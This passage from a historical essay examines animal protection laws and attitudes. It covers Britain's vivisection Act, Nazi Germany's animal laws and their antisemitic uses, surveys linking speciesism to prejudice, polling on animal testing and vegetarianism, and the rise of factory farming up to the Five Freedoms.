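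Petitions on this scale suggest that the public still cared about dogs. The claim that the experiments were useless had probably become harder to believe, since they had produced diphtheria antitoxin and other treatments. Campaigners had split in 1898 over whether to accept gradual reform. During the First World War they also opposed compulsory vaccination, and MPs called them unpatriotic. Four ministers in the first Labour cabinet, in 1924, had once supported abolition, but none acted on it in office.

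### A restraint or a licence?

French regards the Act as fairly ineffective because the research lobby had so much influence over licensing. Another historian, Shmuely, replies that the lobby worked with the inspectors to keep experiments within the law. Both could be right, since scientists who wanted to avoid scandal had reason both to protect careless colleagues and to discipline them.

Some evidence suggests that researchers showed restraint. When campaigners said in the 1920s that students still watched prolonged and agonising demonstrations, the physiologist J. B. S. Haldane offered £100 for proof of a single cruel one in the previous ten years, and nobody claimed it. A government committee under Sir Sydney Littlewood concluded in 1965 that the Act had been "generally effective" and that there was no basis for general suspicion of researchers. But the committee also found the inspectorate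 understaffed. In 1963 there were six inspectors for 5,932 active licence holders, or nearly a thousand each, so the good record depended partly on trusting researchers. Successive governments added inspectors but put off new legislation, and a minister said there were still no plans for any (Hansard, 1975).

It is harder to say how much of the restraint was due to the Act. Anaesthetics were spreading before 1876, and respectable physiologists already said they used them. The law probably mattered most for people like Klein, who would otherwise have had little reason to use anaesthetics.

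The case for seeing the Act as a licence is also good. In 1875 one witness told the commissioners that anaesthetics had made physiologists less reluctant to experiment. Defenders of research later cited the official returns as proof that nothing was wrong, and *Vivisection* assured readers in 1920 that the practice was no longer a "dark and shrouded mystery". But animal experiments would probably have increased anyway. Laboratories used more animals because bacteriologists had found new uses for them and other laws required the testing of medicines, neither of which depended on the Act.

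The Act set no limit on the number of animals used. A Home Secretary could attach a limit to a particular licence, but any number of people could apply for one. The Act's main protection, anaesthesia, was also designed for surgery, while most of the animals it covered were injected or dosed and then left without an anaesthetic, whether or not they fell ill.

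## Does concern for animals go together with concern for people?

Hitler's government passed dozens of measures to protect animals while it stripped Jews of their rights, and within a decade it was murdering millions of people. Nazi Germany is therefore the hardest case for the idea that a country that protects animals will also be kinder to people, which we might expect if Kant was right that cruelty to animals dulls people's sympathy for one another.

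### What the Nazi laws did

On 21 April 1933, less than three months after Hitler took office, the government required slaughterers to stun warm-blooded animals before bleeding them. Offenders faced a fine or up to six months in prison. The law made kosher slaughter illegal, because that practice requires the animal to be conscious when its throat is cut. The clauses translated by Tschentscher in *Law About the Slaughter of Animals* don't mention Jews, but the preamble does. Arluke and Sax (1992), in *Understanding Nazi Animal Protection and the Holocaust*, quote its description of killing without anaesthesia as "universal among Jews though not confined to them".

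That August, Hermann Göring, who headed the Prussian government, announced on the radio that he was ending the torture of laboratory animals. He threatened to send anyone who still treated animals as lifeless property to a concentration camp. Prussia and Bavaria banned vivisection, but the Nazis soon retreated from the bans.

The Reich Animal Protection Act of 24 November 1933 allowed experiments under conditions much like Britain's. According to the translation in German History in Documents and Images' *Animal Protection Law*, the Interior Minister could give permits to scientific institutions. Their researchers had to use anaesthetics unless the head scientist judged that this would defeat the experiment's purpose, and could use horses, dogs, cats or monkeys only if no other animal would do. The Act also required them to use no more animals than the research question needed, which British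 law did not. But it exempted routine testing of serums and vaccines from nearly all these conditions. Such testing was already a large part of British laboratory work, so the exemption probably mattered a good deal.

Outside the laboratory, the Act forbade people to abandon pets, train dogs on live cats or tear the legs off live frogs. The worst cruelty carried up to two years in prison. Germany's older criminal code had punished cruelty only if it happened in public or caused offence, but the new Act dropped both conditions. German legal writers of the period described protecting animals for their own sake as a new idea in law.

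The Act restricted farmers less. Torturing an animal was illegal only if it served no "reasonable, justified purpose", and farmers could castrate young calves and pigs without an anaesthetic. The Act banned the force-feeding of poultry but left ministers to decide when the ban would start. If a court was unsure whether a farmer had neglected or overworked an animal, it had to consult the regime's agricultural authority.

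Later measures dealt with other animals. In 1936 the government ordered restaurants to kill lobsters and crabs by dropping them one at a time into rapidly boiling water, after two officials had written a scholarly treatise on the subject. New hunting laws in the mid-1930s banned chasing game with hounds, about seventy years before England and Wales did. Other hunting continued under Göring, a keen hunter. The preface to the 1935 hunting laws referred to producing a "stronger and healthier breed", which shows concern for the stock of deer rather than for individual deer. A nature protection law of 1935 let officials create reserves and protect rare species, but exempted land used by the armed forces or vital industries.

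It isn't clear how strictly the authorities enforced these rules, particularly outside Prussia, and animal experiments continued. In 1941 Himmler, the head of the SS, approved a sterilisation study on camp prisoners based on premature results from rodents. More often, camp doctors used prisoners to try procedures that nobody had tested on animals.

The Nazi regime's kindness to pets did not benefit Jewish owners or their animals. In May 1942 the regime forbade Jews to keep pets or even give them to friends. Victor Klemperer, a scholar in Dresden, recorded in his diary that his wife had a vet kill their tomcat, which they had kept for eleven years, because they would otherwise have had to hand the cat over.

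### Why the regime passed them

German campaigners had wanted laws like these for decades. By the end of the nineteenth century they were campaigning mainly against vivisection and kosher slaughter, and some states and towns had already passed animal laws. Arluke and Sax think that, apart from its penalties, the November Act went little further than British law in many respects. West Germany kept the Act until 1972, and its replacement took over essential provisions, according to *German Animal Welfare Act* by DRZE, a German bioethics centre. So most of the Act's contents didn't depend on Nazi ideas.

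But antisemites had been prominent in the movement for half a century. The composer Richard Wagner gave money to the anti-vivisection society in Dresden, portrayed vivisectors as Jewish and supported breaking into laboratories. Friedrich Zöllner, a well-known astrophysicist, combined opposition to vivisection with antisemitism in an 1880 book. *The Zoophilist*, the magazine of Frances Power Cobbe's society in London, praised the book in a review and repeated its complaints about Jews in medicine and the press. Göring followed this tradition in August 1933 when he blamed the law's neglect of animals on people "alien to the nation".

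Antisemitism can't explain every rule, though. Observant Jews don't eat lobster, so the officials who worried about how to boil one were probably not trying to harm Jews. Arluke and Sax think we can't know whether the leaders' motives were sincere, and Gibbs (2018), in *Animal Law in Nazi Germany*, asks again whether the laws were meant to protect animals or to serve a social agenda. The evidence about the leaders' private feelings is poor. Many people who knew Hitler described his fondness for dogs, but propagandists also photographed him with dogs to make him look modest and simple.

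Arluke and Sax's main explanation is that Nazi ideology ranked living things by supposed racial purity rather than by whether they were human. "Aryan" Germans came first, and some admired animals came above Jews and Slavs, whom propaganda grouped with vermin. Someone who believed this could protect a horse and work a prisoner to death without seeing a contradiction. Deutschlandmuseum's *The first German animal welfare law* describes a similar division among animals, in which dogs and horses were honoured and rats despised. Himmler told SS officers that Germans alone had a decent attitude to animals and would take the same attitude to "these human animals", but that worrying about them would be a crime against German blood.

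The two scholars also suggest that the Holocaust may have depended on this blurring of the boundary between people and animals, an argument Sax developed in a later book, *Animals in the Third Reich*. One piece of their evidence looks weak. They read a clause of the November Act as requiring owners to kill old and sick animals whose lives had become a torment, and they compare it with the regime's murder of disabled people from 1939. But the clause only forbids people to pass on or acquire such an animal for any purpose other than immediate, painless killing. It seems meant to stop dealers from buying worn-out horses and working them until they collapsed.

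### Reformers who took up both causes

In Britain and the United States, many founders of the animal protection movement also campaigned for vulnerable people. Wilberforce is the most famous. Thomas Fowell Buxton, who chaired the SPCA's founding meeting in 1824, took over the parliamentary campaign against slavery from him and led it until Parliament abolished slavery in most British colonies in 1833. Cobbe's 1878 article "Wife-Torture in England" helped win a law allowing magistrates to grant separation orders to women whose husbands had assaulted them.

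Child protection had an even closer connection to animal protection. In 1874 a church worker in New York, Etta Wheeler, could find nobody willing to rescue a girl named Mary Ellen Wilson from a foster mother who beat her. She went to Henry Bergh of the American SPCA. Bergh's lawyer, Elbridge Gerry, brought the case to court using an ordinary procedure for removing a person from unlawful custody. He did not argue that the girl was legally an animal, as a popular version of the story has it. The foster mother went to prison for a year, and Bergh and Gerry then helped found a society for the prevention of cruelty to children.

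These careers show that the two kinds of concern can support each other. But the careers are a poor guide to how often that happens, because a fairly small circle of well-off religious people sat on the committees of many Victorian charities, and historians remember the busiest of them. These reformers' sympathy for people also had limits. Buxton, the chairman, wanted the SPCA to improve the "lower orders", and Cobbe's society owned the magazine that praised Zöllner.

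### What the surveys find

Psychologists have used questionnaires to test the connection in ordinary people. Caviola, Everett and Faber (2018), in *The Moral Standing of Animals*, built a six-item scale of speciesism and gave it to 242 American adults along with standard scales of prejudice. They also measured social dominance orientation, a liking for hierarchy among groups, with items such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups". Dhont, Hodson and Leite (2016), in *The Social Dominance Human-Animal Relations Model*, ran similar surveys in three countries, and Jaeger (2024), in *Prejudice Across Species Lines*, used existing survey data from much larger samples.

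The table gives their correlations. A correlation of 0 means two scores have no linear relation, and 1 means they rise together perfectly.

| Study | Sample | What it compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caviola and colleagues | 242 American adults | Speciesism and sexism | 0.41 |
| | | Speciesism and racism | 0.32 |
| | | Speciesism and homophobia | 0.17 |
| | | Speciesism and social dominance | 0.42 |
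| Dhont and colleagues | 118 Belgian students | Speciesism and ethnic prejudice | 0.32 |
| | 198 British students and parents | Speciesism and ethnic prejudice | 0.19 |
| | 573 white American adults | Speciesism and ethnic prejudice | 0.21 |
| Jaeger | 1,566 Dutch adults | Prejudice against immigrants and eleven measures of attitudes to meat and meat-eating | about 0.08 to 0.22 |

All of these correlations point in the same direction, and most are small. Caviola and colleagues report the one for homophobia as highly significant, but a correlation of 0.17 among 242 people narrowly misses the strict threshold they set.

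Jaeger also analysed answers from 56,759 people in 46 European countries. People who said they would not want a neighbour of another race had 28 per cent higher odds of agreeing more strongly that humans were meant to rule over nature. Adjusting for sex, age, education, income, religion and politics reduced the figure to 22 per cent. Agreement with this statement is a crude measure of speciesism, because the statement is about nature and doesn't mention animals. Someone might agree with it for religious reasons and still treat animals well.

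Dhont and colleagues think that a preference for hierarchy explains the connection. They pooled their three surveys with an earlier Canadian one and found an average correlation of 0.24 between speciesism and ethnic prejudice, which fell to 0.05 when they controlled for social dominance orientation, a measure of that preference. Caviola and colleagues got a similar result for racism and homophobia, but the link between speciesism and sexism remained.

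The theory is plausible but leaves a lot unexplained, since social dominance accounts for only about 18 per cent of the variation in speciesism. Dhont and colleagues also accept that people who like hierarchy may not particularly want to dominate animals. Such people may instead resist a higher status for animals because that would make ranking people harder to justify. The researchers' surveys can't show which explanation is right, because they measured everything at one time and didn't test the effect of changing anyone's attitudes.

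### How the exception fits

A correlation of 0.24 allows for many exceptions. If both scores follow a bell curve, about 58 out of every 100 people with above-average ethnic prejudice will also be more speciesist than average, and 42 will be less speciesist. It is therefore ordinary for a survey to include people who are hostile to minorities and unusually concerned about animals. Hitler's government was also not a random sample. It was a few men making law for a whole country, and a pattern among Belgian students is weak evidence of what those men would do with that power.

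Nazi Germany may not be much of an exception to the theory about hierarchy, since its leaders ranked both animals and people in hierarchies. Affection for a dog also shows little about a person's view of animals in general. *Liking but devaluing animals* (Caviola and Capraro, 2020) notes that valuing pets over other animals is only moderately correlated with valuing humans over animals.

Nazi Germany is evidence against Kant's hope that kindness to animals will spread to people. According to its introduction, the regime's animal protection law was meant to strengthen compassion among Germans, but any compassion it produced did not save the regime's victims.

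There is much less reason to conclude that concern for animals made the Nazis cruel. They had organised a boycott of Jewish shops and begun dismissing Jewish civil servants before they passed the slaughter law. Antisemitism was also far older than the animal protection movement, and had led to massacres in places that had no such movement. Britain had similar animal laws without a similar result, and West Germany, a democracy, kept the November Act for more than two decades. The case does show that people who already hate a minority can use animal protection as a respectable way to attack it.

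There is also some evidence against the idea that blurring the line between humans and animals is dangerous in itself. Caviola and colleagues describe research in which pointing out similarities between animals and humans increased people's concern for marginalised human groups as well as for animals. That kind of comparison raises the standing of animals, whereas Nazi propaganda degraded people by comparing them to rats, which depended on the audience's contempt for rats.

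## Do people care more about animals than they used to?

Pollsters have asked the public the same questions about animals year after year only since about 2000. The belief that concern grew before then rests on indirect evidence, and partly on a theory about why it should grow.

### Singer's escalator

In *The Expanding Circle*, Singer (1981) argued that ethics grew out of social instincts that favour a person's own group, and that reasoning then carries people beyond the group. Someone who has to justify his conduct to his neighbours can't just say that it benefits him. He needs a reason that a disinterested neighbour could accept, so he has to treat his own interests as one set among many. Having accepted that, he can't easily claim that his society matters more than another just because it is his. Singer compared reasoning to an escalator that people may step onto for a short ride and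 then find hard to leave before the top.

One of his examples is inheritance. Many parts of Europe once confiscated the property of foreigners who died there. France's revolutionaries abolished the rule in 1790 as contrary to human brotherhood. Napoleon's code soon limited this protection to citizens of countries that gave French citizens the same protection, and France dropped that limit in 1819. England kept some restrictions until 1870.

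Singer thought species was as arbitrary a boundary as race, so the same reasoning should extend the circle to every being that can feel pleasure or pain. A mouse's pain would then count as much as a similar pain in a person, although the person also has plans and ideas that a mouse can't have. In 1981 he thought this expansion had barely begun, so his thesis about animals was mostly a forecast.

The forecast depends on arguments changing people's minds. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt found that people often judge first and look for reasons afterwards, and that many keep the judgement even when every reason they offer fails. Singer replied to this work in a 2011 afterword with an example from the psychologist Paul Bloom: babies prefer faces of the race they know best, yet many adults support laws against racial discrimination. This suggests that reasoning can overcome an early bias.

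Singer also came to doubt part of his own argument. The fact that my interests are one set among many doesn't prove the moral claim that they are no more important than yours. If that's right, someone could stop widening his moral concern partway without contradicting himself.

### What dropped out of the circle

In the essay *The Narrowing Circle*, Gwern objects that accounts of expanding moral concern include the groups that gained it and leave out those that lost it. Ancient Greeks took their gods' wishes so seriously that when a messenger reported meeting Pan on the road, his city made up for neglecting the god's sacrifices. Families once made offerings to their dead and kept land in trust for them, whereas many people today can't name their great-grandparents. Snakes were once sacred in many places but are now seen as ordinary animals. The standing of infants and foetuses has gone back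 and forth. Early Roman law required a father to kill a deformed newborn, Christians later banned infanticide, and many countries now permit abortion.

The obvious reply is that gods and the dead can't suffer, so if the test is sentience, they never belonged in the circle of moral concern. A man who stops sacrificing to Pan has only changed his mind about a fact. Gwern borrows a similar point from C. S. Lewis, who said that people who stop executing witches because they no longer believe in them haven't become any kinder. But the same reasoning also applies when the circle expands. If people began to care about fish because they learned that fish feel pain, they too were partly changing their minds about a fact.

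Gwern also complains that the thesis becomes true by definition if its defenders can say that everything excluded was never a proper member. This is less of a problem if they name the test in advance and count losses as well as gains. The losses would include sacred animals such as temple snakes, because people once protected them, even if they did so for a god's sake rather than the animals' own.

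Gwern also suspects that people look more moral when acting morally requires less sacrifice. The United States hasn't executed anyone for treason in decades, perhaps because no traitor could now do it much harm. People might likewise become gentler with animals as they need them less. Martin's Act is a partial counterexample. Parliament passed it while London still depended on horses, but it didn't require anyone to give up a horse.

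Concern for animals may still have grown, but a general law of moral expansion is too doubtful to settle the question, so we need evidence about animals specifically.

### Twenty-five years of polling

Gallup, the American polling company, asks adults every May whether they find various practices morally acceptable. In 2001, 65 per cent accepted medical testing on animals, according to the campaign group Rise for Animals. The Washington Times (2026) reported that this had fallen to a record low of 45 per cent by 2026. Acceptance of buying and wearing fur dipped and recovered over the same period, and was 57 per cent in Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*. The table's figures for 2004, 2008 and 2025 come from Kiefer's *Americans Unruffled by Animal Testing*, Faunalytics' *Gallup Values And Beliefs Survey* and Baptist Standard.

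| Year | Medical testing on animals is acceptable | Wearing fur is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 65% | about 60% |
| 2004 | 62% | 63% |
| 2008 | 56% | 54% |
| 2025 | 47% | 61% |
| 2026 | 45% | 57% |

A 20-point fall is far too large to be sampling error. It also went against the general trend. Gallup's *Trends in U.S. Adults' Acceptance of Moral and Values Behaviors* reports that Americans became more accepting of most of the practices on the list between 2001 and 2025.

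The most recent change is less certain. In *Public Opinion Reaches a Tipping Point on Animal Testing*, the anti-vivisection society NAVS celebrates 2026 as the first year in which more Americans called testing wrong (48 per cent) than acceptable. But the figure comes from a Gallup poll of 1,001 people with a margin of error of 4 points (Rosary Team, *Gallup poll*, 2026), so opinion may have been evenly split. Americans also became stricter that year about birth control and gambling, which suggests a change of mood that had little to do with animals.

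Attitudes to fur don't fit well with reading the series as growing concern for animals in general. A mink coat is harder to justify than a cancer drug, so acceptance of fur should have fallen at least as far as acceptance of medical testing. Instead, adults under 35 are now the age group most accepting of fur, although they are less accepting of medical testing than older people are. The age gap over testing already existed in 2004, when, according to Kiefer, 47 per cent of adults under 30 found it acceptable, compared with 65 per cent of older adults.

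Republicans in particular have turned against animal testing, which has brought their views closer to those of Democrats. Some people may have lost trust in medical researchers, or come to believe that computers and human tissue can replace animals, and Gallup's question doesn't distinguish these reasons from sympathy for animals. The series is good evidence that Americans have turned against animal testing, but weak evidence that they care more about animals overall.

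It also tells us little about other countries. When Gallup asked about medical testing on animals in 2003, most Britons called it morally wrong, while most Canadians and Americans accepted it. In 2026, the share of Americans who call it wrong is still just short of a majority.

### Vegetarians by name and by diet

Giving up meat takes more effort than answering a pollster. Religious vegetarianism in India is ancient, but the organised movement in Britain dates from 1847, when campaigners founded the Vegetarian Society. Many early members had religious or health reasons as well as sympathy for animals. In 1944 a small group who avoided milk and eggs as well as meat founded the Vegan Society and coined the word "vegan". They argued that producing milk and eggs also involves exploiting and killing animals.

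Both societies still exist, but few people have followed their example. In polls between the late 1990s and 2023, roughly 4 to 6 per cent of Americans called themselves vegetarian, with no upward trend. About 5.5 per cent of respondents to a 2018 Oklahoma State University survey said they were vegetarian or vegan, according to Faunalytics' *Consumer Attitudes On Food And Slaughterhouses*.

Researchers find fewer vegetarians when they ask people what they eat. Between 2 and 6 per cent of Americans call themselves vegetarian but report eating some meat when they fill in a detailed food questionnaire. Only about 1 per cent call themselves vegetarian and report eating none. Fewer than 0.4 per cent of adults reported consuming no animal products on either of two separate days, and even that may overstate the number of vegans, since some of them might have consumed animal products on other days.

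Diet is an imperfect measure of concern, because some people give up meat for their health, and others worry about animals but still eat them. But if concern had grown enough to change what many Americans eat, there should be more vegetarians by now.

### The people who would ban slaughterhouses

In 2017 the Sentience Institute, an American research group, asked 1,094 adults whether they agreed with the statement "I support a ban on slaughterhouses". Among those who gave an opinion, 47 per cent agreed, and 49 per cent supported a ban on factory farming. The slaughterhouse figure "frankly seemed outrageous" to researchers at Oklahoma State University, in a country where more than 90 per cent of people regularly eat meat. They put the statement in their own survey, and 47 per cent also agreed (Illinois Extension, 2018).

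The researchers then asked the people who had agreed whether they knew that slaughterhouses are where livestock are turned into meat, and that people couldn't eat meat without them. About 27 per cent of them said they hadn't known. Changing their answers to "no" lowered support to 34 per cent. More people were probably confused than said so, because it is embarrassing to admit that you didn't understand something you have just endorsed.

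The Oklahoma researchers also suspected that the order of the questions had affected the answers. People had first read statements about discomfort with the way the food industry uses animals, and might have wanted their later answers to match their earlier ones. The Sentience Institute had itself warned of this, and had worded most of its statements in the same direction. But in *Can Identity Theory Improve Survey Design?*, Britton and Norwood (2022) tested whether earlier answers influence later ones and found only small effects.

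Changing the question made more difference. In Britton and Norwood's survey, fewer people agreed when the statement also committed them to giving up meat. In 2022 other researchers presented the ban as a proposal before Congress, gave an argument on each side, and asked some respondents to explain their answers. The table counts people without an opinion as not supporting a ban, so its 2017 figure is lower than the published 47 per cent.

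| Year | What respondents were asked | Support for a ban |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Whether they support a ban on slaughterhouses | 43% |
| 2018 | The same | 47% |
| 2018 | The same, after correcting for people who hadn't understood | 34% |
| 2019 | The same | 26% |
| 2019 | Whether they support a ban "and will stop eating meat" | 18% |
| 2022 | Whether they support a proposal in Congress, after arguments for and against | 20% |
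| 2022 | The same, with a request to explain the answer | 8% |
| 2022 | The same request, in a larger survey | 16% |

The 8 per cent comes from only 350 people, and the true figure could plausibly be from 4 to 14 per cent. The 2022 wording wasn't neutral either, since the argument against the ban included the claim that existing practices were humane. Still, it is hard to believe that nearly half of Americans would close the slaughterhouses. In the 2017 survey, 97 per cent also agreed that eating meat or being vegetarian is a personal choice.

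Many people probably took "slaughterhouse" to mean a place where animals suffer, and were objecting to the suffering. They want to eat animals but also want them treated well. That would also explain why people vote against cages for hens while buying eggs from caged ones. And it would explain why, in a 2023 survey by the American SPCA that Sentient Media describes, 75 per cent of Americans favoured a ban on new factory farms, which would leave existing farms running.

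A survey question that exaggerates support can still detect change if the wording stays the same and it exaggerates by a similar amount each time. Measured this way, attitudes changed little between 2017 and 2021. *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey* (Ladak and Anthis, 2022) put support for a slaughterhouse ban at 49.1 per cent in 2021, again leaving out people with no opinion, which was only two points higher than in 2017. Ladak had found that attitudes between 2017 and 2020 were stable or moved slightly in the industry's favour. However, slow change could easily fail to show up over only four years.

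### Cruelty in books

Books go back much further than polls. In *Twentieth century morality*, Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam (2019) traced 304 moral words and word stems through English-language books published between 1900 and 2007. They sorted the words into groups, including one about harm, suffering and care. They expressed each word's frequency as a percentage of its peak, then averaged the percentages in each group, so that common words wouldn't dominate the average. The use of harm words declined gradually until about 1960, apart from rises around the two world wars, and rose steeply from about 1980.

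The researchers counted words without recording who was being harmed, so the counts don't show whether compassion for animals grew. "Cruelty" counts the same in a book about prisons as in one about pigs, and the wartime rises were presumably about people. General moral words such as "good" and "evil" also rebounded after 1980, so part of the change may be that writers moralised more about everything.

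The sample has problems too. Most of the books came from university libraries, so they may not reflect what the public thought, and scientific works may have become a larger share of the collection over time. Words also change meaning. *Evolution of the Moral Lexicon* (Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "discrimination", which in the 1800s usually meant telling things apart and now usually means treating people unjustly. If researchers count words without accounting for such shifts, they can mistake a change in a word's meaning for a change in morals.

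A better test would look at which words appear near one another. Wheeler and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Garten and colleagues examined the moral words used near "gay" in American political speeches from 1988 to 2012. Researchers could do the same with a century of books, checking whether words about suffering appear near "hen" and "pig" more often than they used to.

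## Why did factory farming grow while concern for animals grew?

People now kill more than ten times as many land animals for food each year as they did in 1961, although the human population has less than tripled. Almost all the extra animals are birds, and most of them live in crowded sheds.

### From 8 billion animals to 88 billion

Slaughter figures from the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO) go back to 1961. *Lies, damn lies, and statistics* (2021), a post on the vegan blog There's an Elephant in the Room, uses FAO data and gives 2.70 land animals per person for that year, or about 8 billion in all. Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year* describes a continuous rise to 83 billion in 2022. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026) gives a total of 87.9 billion for 2024. These totals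 leave out the male chicks that egg producers kill at hatching because they will never lay eggs.

The table lists the tonnages from the Irish Farmers Journal's *Growth of chicken and pork as the meats of choice* beside the FAO's animal counts.

| Meat | Output in 1961 | Output in 2022 | Animals killed in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poultry | 7.5 million tonnes | 128.3 million tonnes | nearly 80 billion |
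| Pork | 24.7 million tonnes | 123 million tonnes | about 1.5 billion |
| Beef | 27.6 million tonnes | 66.1 million tonnes | about 0.3 billion |

Chickens made up about 75 billion of the birds. Ducks come second and get much less attention, though Faunalytics counts 4.2 billion killed in 2024, more than pigs, sheep and cows combined. Our World in Data's *Animal Welfare* cites estimates of 77 billion and 124 billion for farmed fish killed in 2019. The charity Rethink Priorities has estimated that farms raise at least a trillion insects a year.

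No government publishes a count of factory-farmed animals, so researchers estimate it. For the United States, the Sentience Institute combines the agricultural census, which shows how many animals each farm holds, with official size thresholds for "concentrated animal feeding operations". Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) explains that these operations confine animals for at least 45 days a year, and that a chicken farm counts as medium-sized if it has at least 37,500 birds. Using this method, the Sentience Institute estimates that 99 per cent of American farmed animals are factory-farmed. Cows are the main exception, at about 75 per cent. The thresholds don't measure how much space each animal has, but few farms of that size are likely to give animals much room.

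The world figure is much less certain. Anthis and Anthis (2019), in *Global Farmed & Factory Farmed Animals Estimates*, put it at 74 per cent of the 31 billion farmed land animals alive at any time. They warn that the estimate relies heavily on numbers from the Worldwatch Institute, an environmental research group, whose method is unclear. Their definition of factory farming is also broad. Their spreadsheet includes the 7.8 per cent of hens kept in barns, where they can at least walk about, as well as the 89.7 per cent kept in cages. But a meat chicken lives for about six weeks and a cow for a year or more, so chickens make up a larger share of the animals killed in a year than of those alive on a given day. The factory-farmed share of animals killed is therefore probably higher than 74 per cent.

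### How chickens came indoors

The Bittman Project's *Chicken vs. Beef* notes that for most of history, chicken was a by-product of eggs. Farm families kept a few hens in the yard and ate the ones that stopped laying. They couldn't keep a large flock indoors all year because chicks that got no sunlight developed rickets and their legs failed. In the 1920s scientists identified vitamin D, which birds make in sunlight, and farmers found they could supply it by mixing cod liver oil into the feed.

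In 1923 Cecile Steele, a farmer's wife in Delaware, ordered 50 chicks to replace her laying hens, and the hatchery sent 500 by mistake. She raised them in a shed and sold the survivors for meat at a good profit. Within three years she had room for 10,000 birds, and her neighbours were copying her.

Crowded birds catch diseases from one another, so larger flocks depended on vaccines and drugs. Around 1950, Thomas Jukes and Robert Stokstad of the American drug company Lederle found that chicks grew faster when their feed contained residues from making an antibiotic. Low doses of antibiotics soon became a routine ingredient in feed. The European Union banned antibiotics as growth promoters in 2006 and its poultry industry carried on, so using them for growth may have mattered more for starting factory farming than for sustaining it.

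Breeders produced chickens that grew faster and larger. Between 1946 and 1948 the grocery chain A&P and the US Department of Agriculture ran the Chicken of Tomorrow contest. Breeders sent in eggs, and the organisers hatched them, raised the chicks for 12 weeks under controlled conditions and judged the carcasses for edible meat. Most of the world's meat chickens descend from birds in that contest. In 2014 a Canadian team led by Martin Zuidhof raised chickens of 1957, 1978 and 2005 breeding side by side. At 56 days the 1957 type weighed about 0.9 kg and the 2005 type about 4.2 kg. They ate the same feed, so the difference must come from breeding. Our World in Data's *What are the trade-offs between animal welfare and the environmental impact of meat?* (2024) notes that such rapid growth causes various health problems.

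Feed is the largest cost of raising a chicken, and new maize varieties, synthetic fertiliser and soybean meal made it cheap after the Second World War. Confinement also reduced the amount of feed needed, because a bird that can't move much turns more of its food into flesh. Figures from the National Chicken Council, the American industry's trade association, show the combined result.

| Year | Age at slaughter | Live weight | Feed per kg of bird | Birds that died early |
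|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1925 | 112 days | 1.1 kg | 4.7 kg | 18% |
| 1950 | 70 days | 1.4 kg | 3.0 kg | 8% |
| 2020 | 47 days | 2.9 kg | 1.8 kg | 5% |

The drop in mortality in the last column is a real improvement for the birds. Part of it comes from their shorter lives, but the death rate per day also fell by roughly 40 per cent between 1925 and 2020. Mortality figures don't measure how the surviving birds felt.

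Finally, companies took over ownership of the chickens from farmers. Farmers who owned their birds had to pay for chicks and feed weeks before selling anything, and a fall in prices could ruin them. Feed dealers began to lend to them and then took over the risk. Under the usual contract, a company owns the birds, the feed mill and the slaughterhouse, while the farmer provides a shed and labour for a fee. By the mid-1960s, companies organised this way raised about 90 per cent of American meat chickens. Many companies pay more to farmers whose flocks need less feed to gain weight than their neighbours' flocks do. A farmer concerned about the birds' welfare can keep the shed clean, but the company chooses the breed and usually how many the farmer raises.

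### Why farmers had to follow

The economist Willard Cochrane described in 1958 how falling prices keep farmers on a treadmill. Suppose chicken sells for $2.00 a kilogram and costs every farmer $1.80 to produce. One farmer moves her birds into a crowded shed, cuts her costs to $1.40 and earns 60 cents a kilogram instead of 20. Others copy her, more chicken reaches the market and the price falls to $1.50. She now earns 10 cents a kilogram, less than she did before she built the shed. A neighbour who still keeps his birds outdoors because he thinks it is kinder loses 30 cents a kilogram. He can copy the others, find customers who will pay at least 30 cents extra, or give up farming.

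An industry can become much harsher without any farmer coming to care less about animals. The farmers who most dislike the harsher methods may also be the first to leave the industry. Shoppers get most of the savings from these methods, and few of them ever see how farming has changed. A farmer could more easily use kinder methods if a law required them of all his competitors, including foreign ones, because the price would then have to cover the cost of those methods.

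### People, appetite and the size of the animal

The number of animals killed depends on three things:

animals killed = people × meat per person ÷ meat per animal

World meat output rose from 71 million tonnes in 1961 to 361 million in 2022. The averages in the table are those totals divided by the number of people and by the number of animals.

| | 1961 | 2022 | Effect on animals killed |
|---|---|---|---|
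| People | 3.1 billion | 8.0 billion | × 2.6 |
| Meat per person | 23 kg | 45 kg | × 2 |
| Meat per animal | 8.6 kg | 4.3 kg | × 2 |
| Land animals killed | 8.3 billion | 83 billion | × 10 |

The last factor is animal size. Individual chickens and pigs got heavier, which by itself would have reduced the number killed, but people added so much chicken to their diets that the average animal killed became half the size. According to *From pork to poultry*, an article by the fact-checking group foodfacts.org, poultry supply rose from under 3 kg per person to about 17 kg over the period, while beef stayed at around 9 kg.

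Our World in Data gives average yields of 360 kg of meat from a cow and 1.7 kg from a chicken. A household that eats 36 kg of beef a year therefore eats a tenth of a cow. If it switches to the same weight of chicken, it eats 21 birds, about 210 times as many animals. The ratio is smaller if we count time alive instead of deaths. If the cow lives 18 months and each chicken six weeks, the switch raises the total from about 55 days of animal life a year to about 890, or 16 times as much.

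Chickens probably also have worse lives than beef cattle. In a British study that Our World in Data describes, chicken farms failed most of the country's minimum standards, while beef farms met all but one. Yet people who care about the climate have a good reason to switch from beef to chicken, since beef causes about seven times the greenhouse gas emissions per gram of protein, according to the environmental research group WRI. Concern for the environment can thus increase the number of animals on factory farms.

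### *Animal Machines* and the Five Freedoms

The British public learned about the new methods mainly from Ruth Harrison's book *Animal Machines* (1964). Harrison began looking into farms after a campaign group sent her a leaflet about veal calves. She described calves confined in narrow crates and fed a diet low in iron, which kept their flesh pale, and hens kept in rows of wire cages. Rachel Carson, whose *Silent Spring* had recently alarmed the public about pesticides, wrote the foreword. Harrison pointed out that people call it cruelty when one person is unkind to one animal, but condone it when many people are unkind to many animals for profit.

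The government quickly appointed a committee under the zoologist F. W. Rogers Brambell, which reported in 1965. The committee didn't accept farmers' argument that an animal that grows or lays well must be doing well. It was right not to, because a bird bred to gain weight will gain it even if its legs hurt. The committee said an animal should at least have room to turn round, groom itself, get up, lie down and stretch its limbs.

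In 1979 an official advisory body, the Farm Animal Welfare Council, developed this minimum into the Five Freedoms. In their later wording, these are freedom from hunger and thirst; freedom from discomfort; freedom from pain, injury or disease; freedom to express normal behaviour; and freedom from fear and distress. They became probably the best-known statement of what farmers owe their animals.

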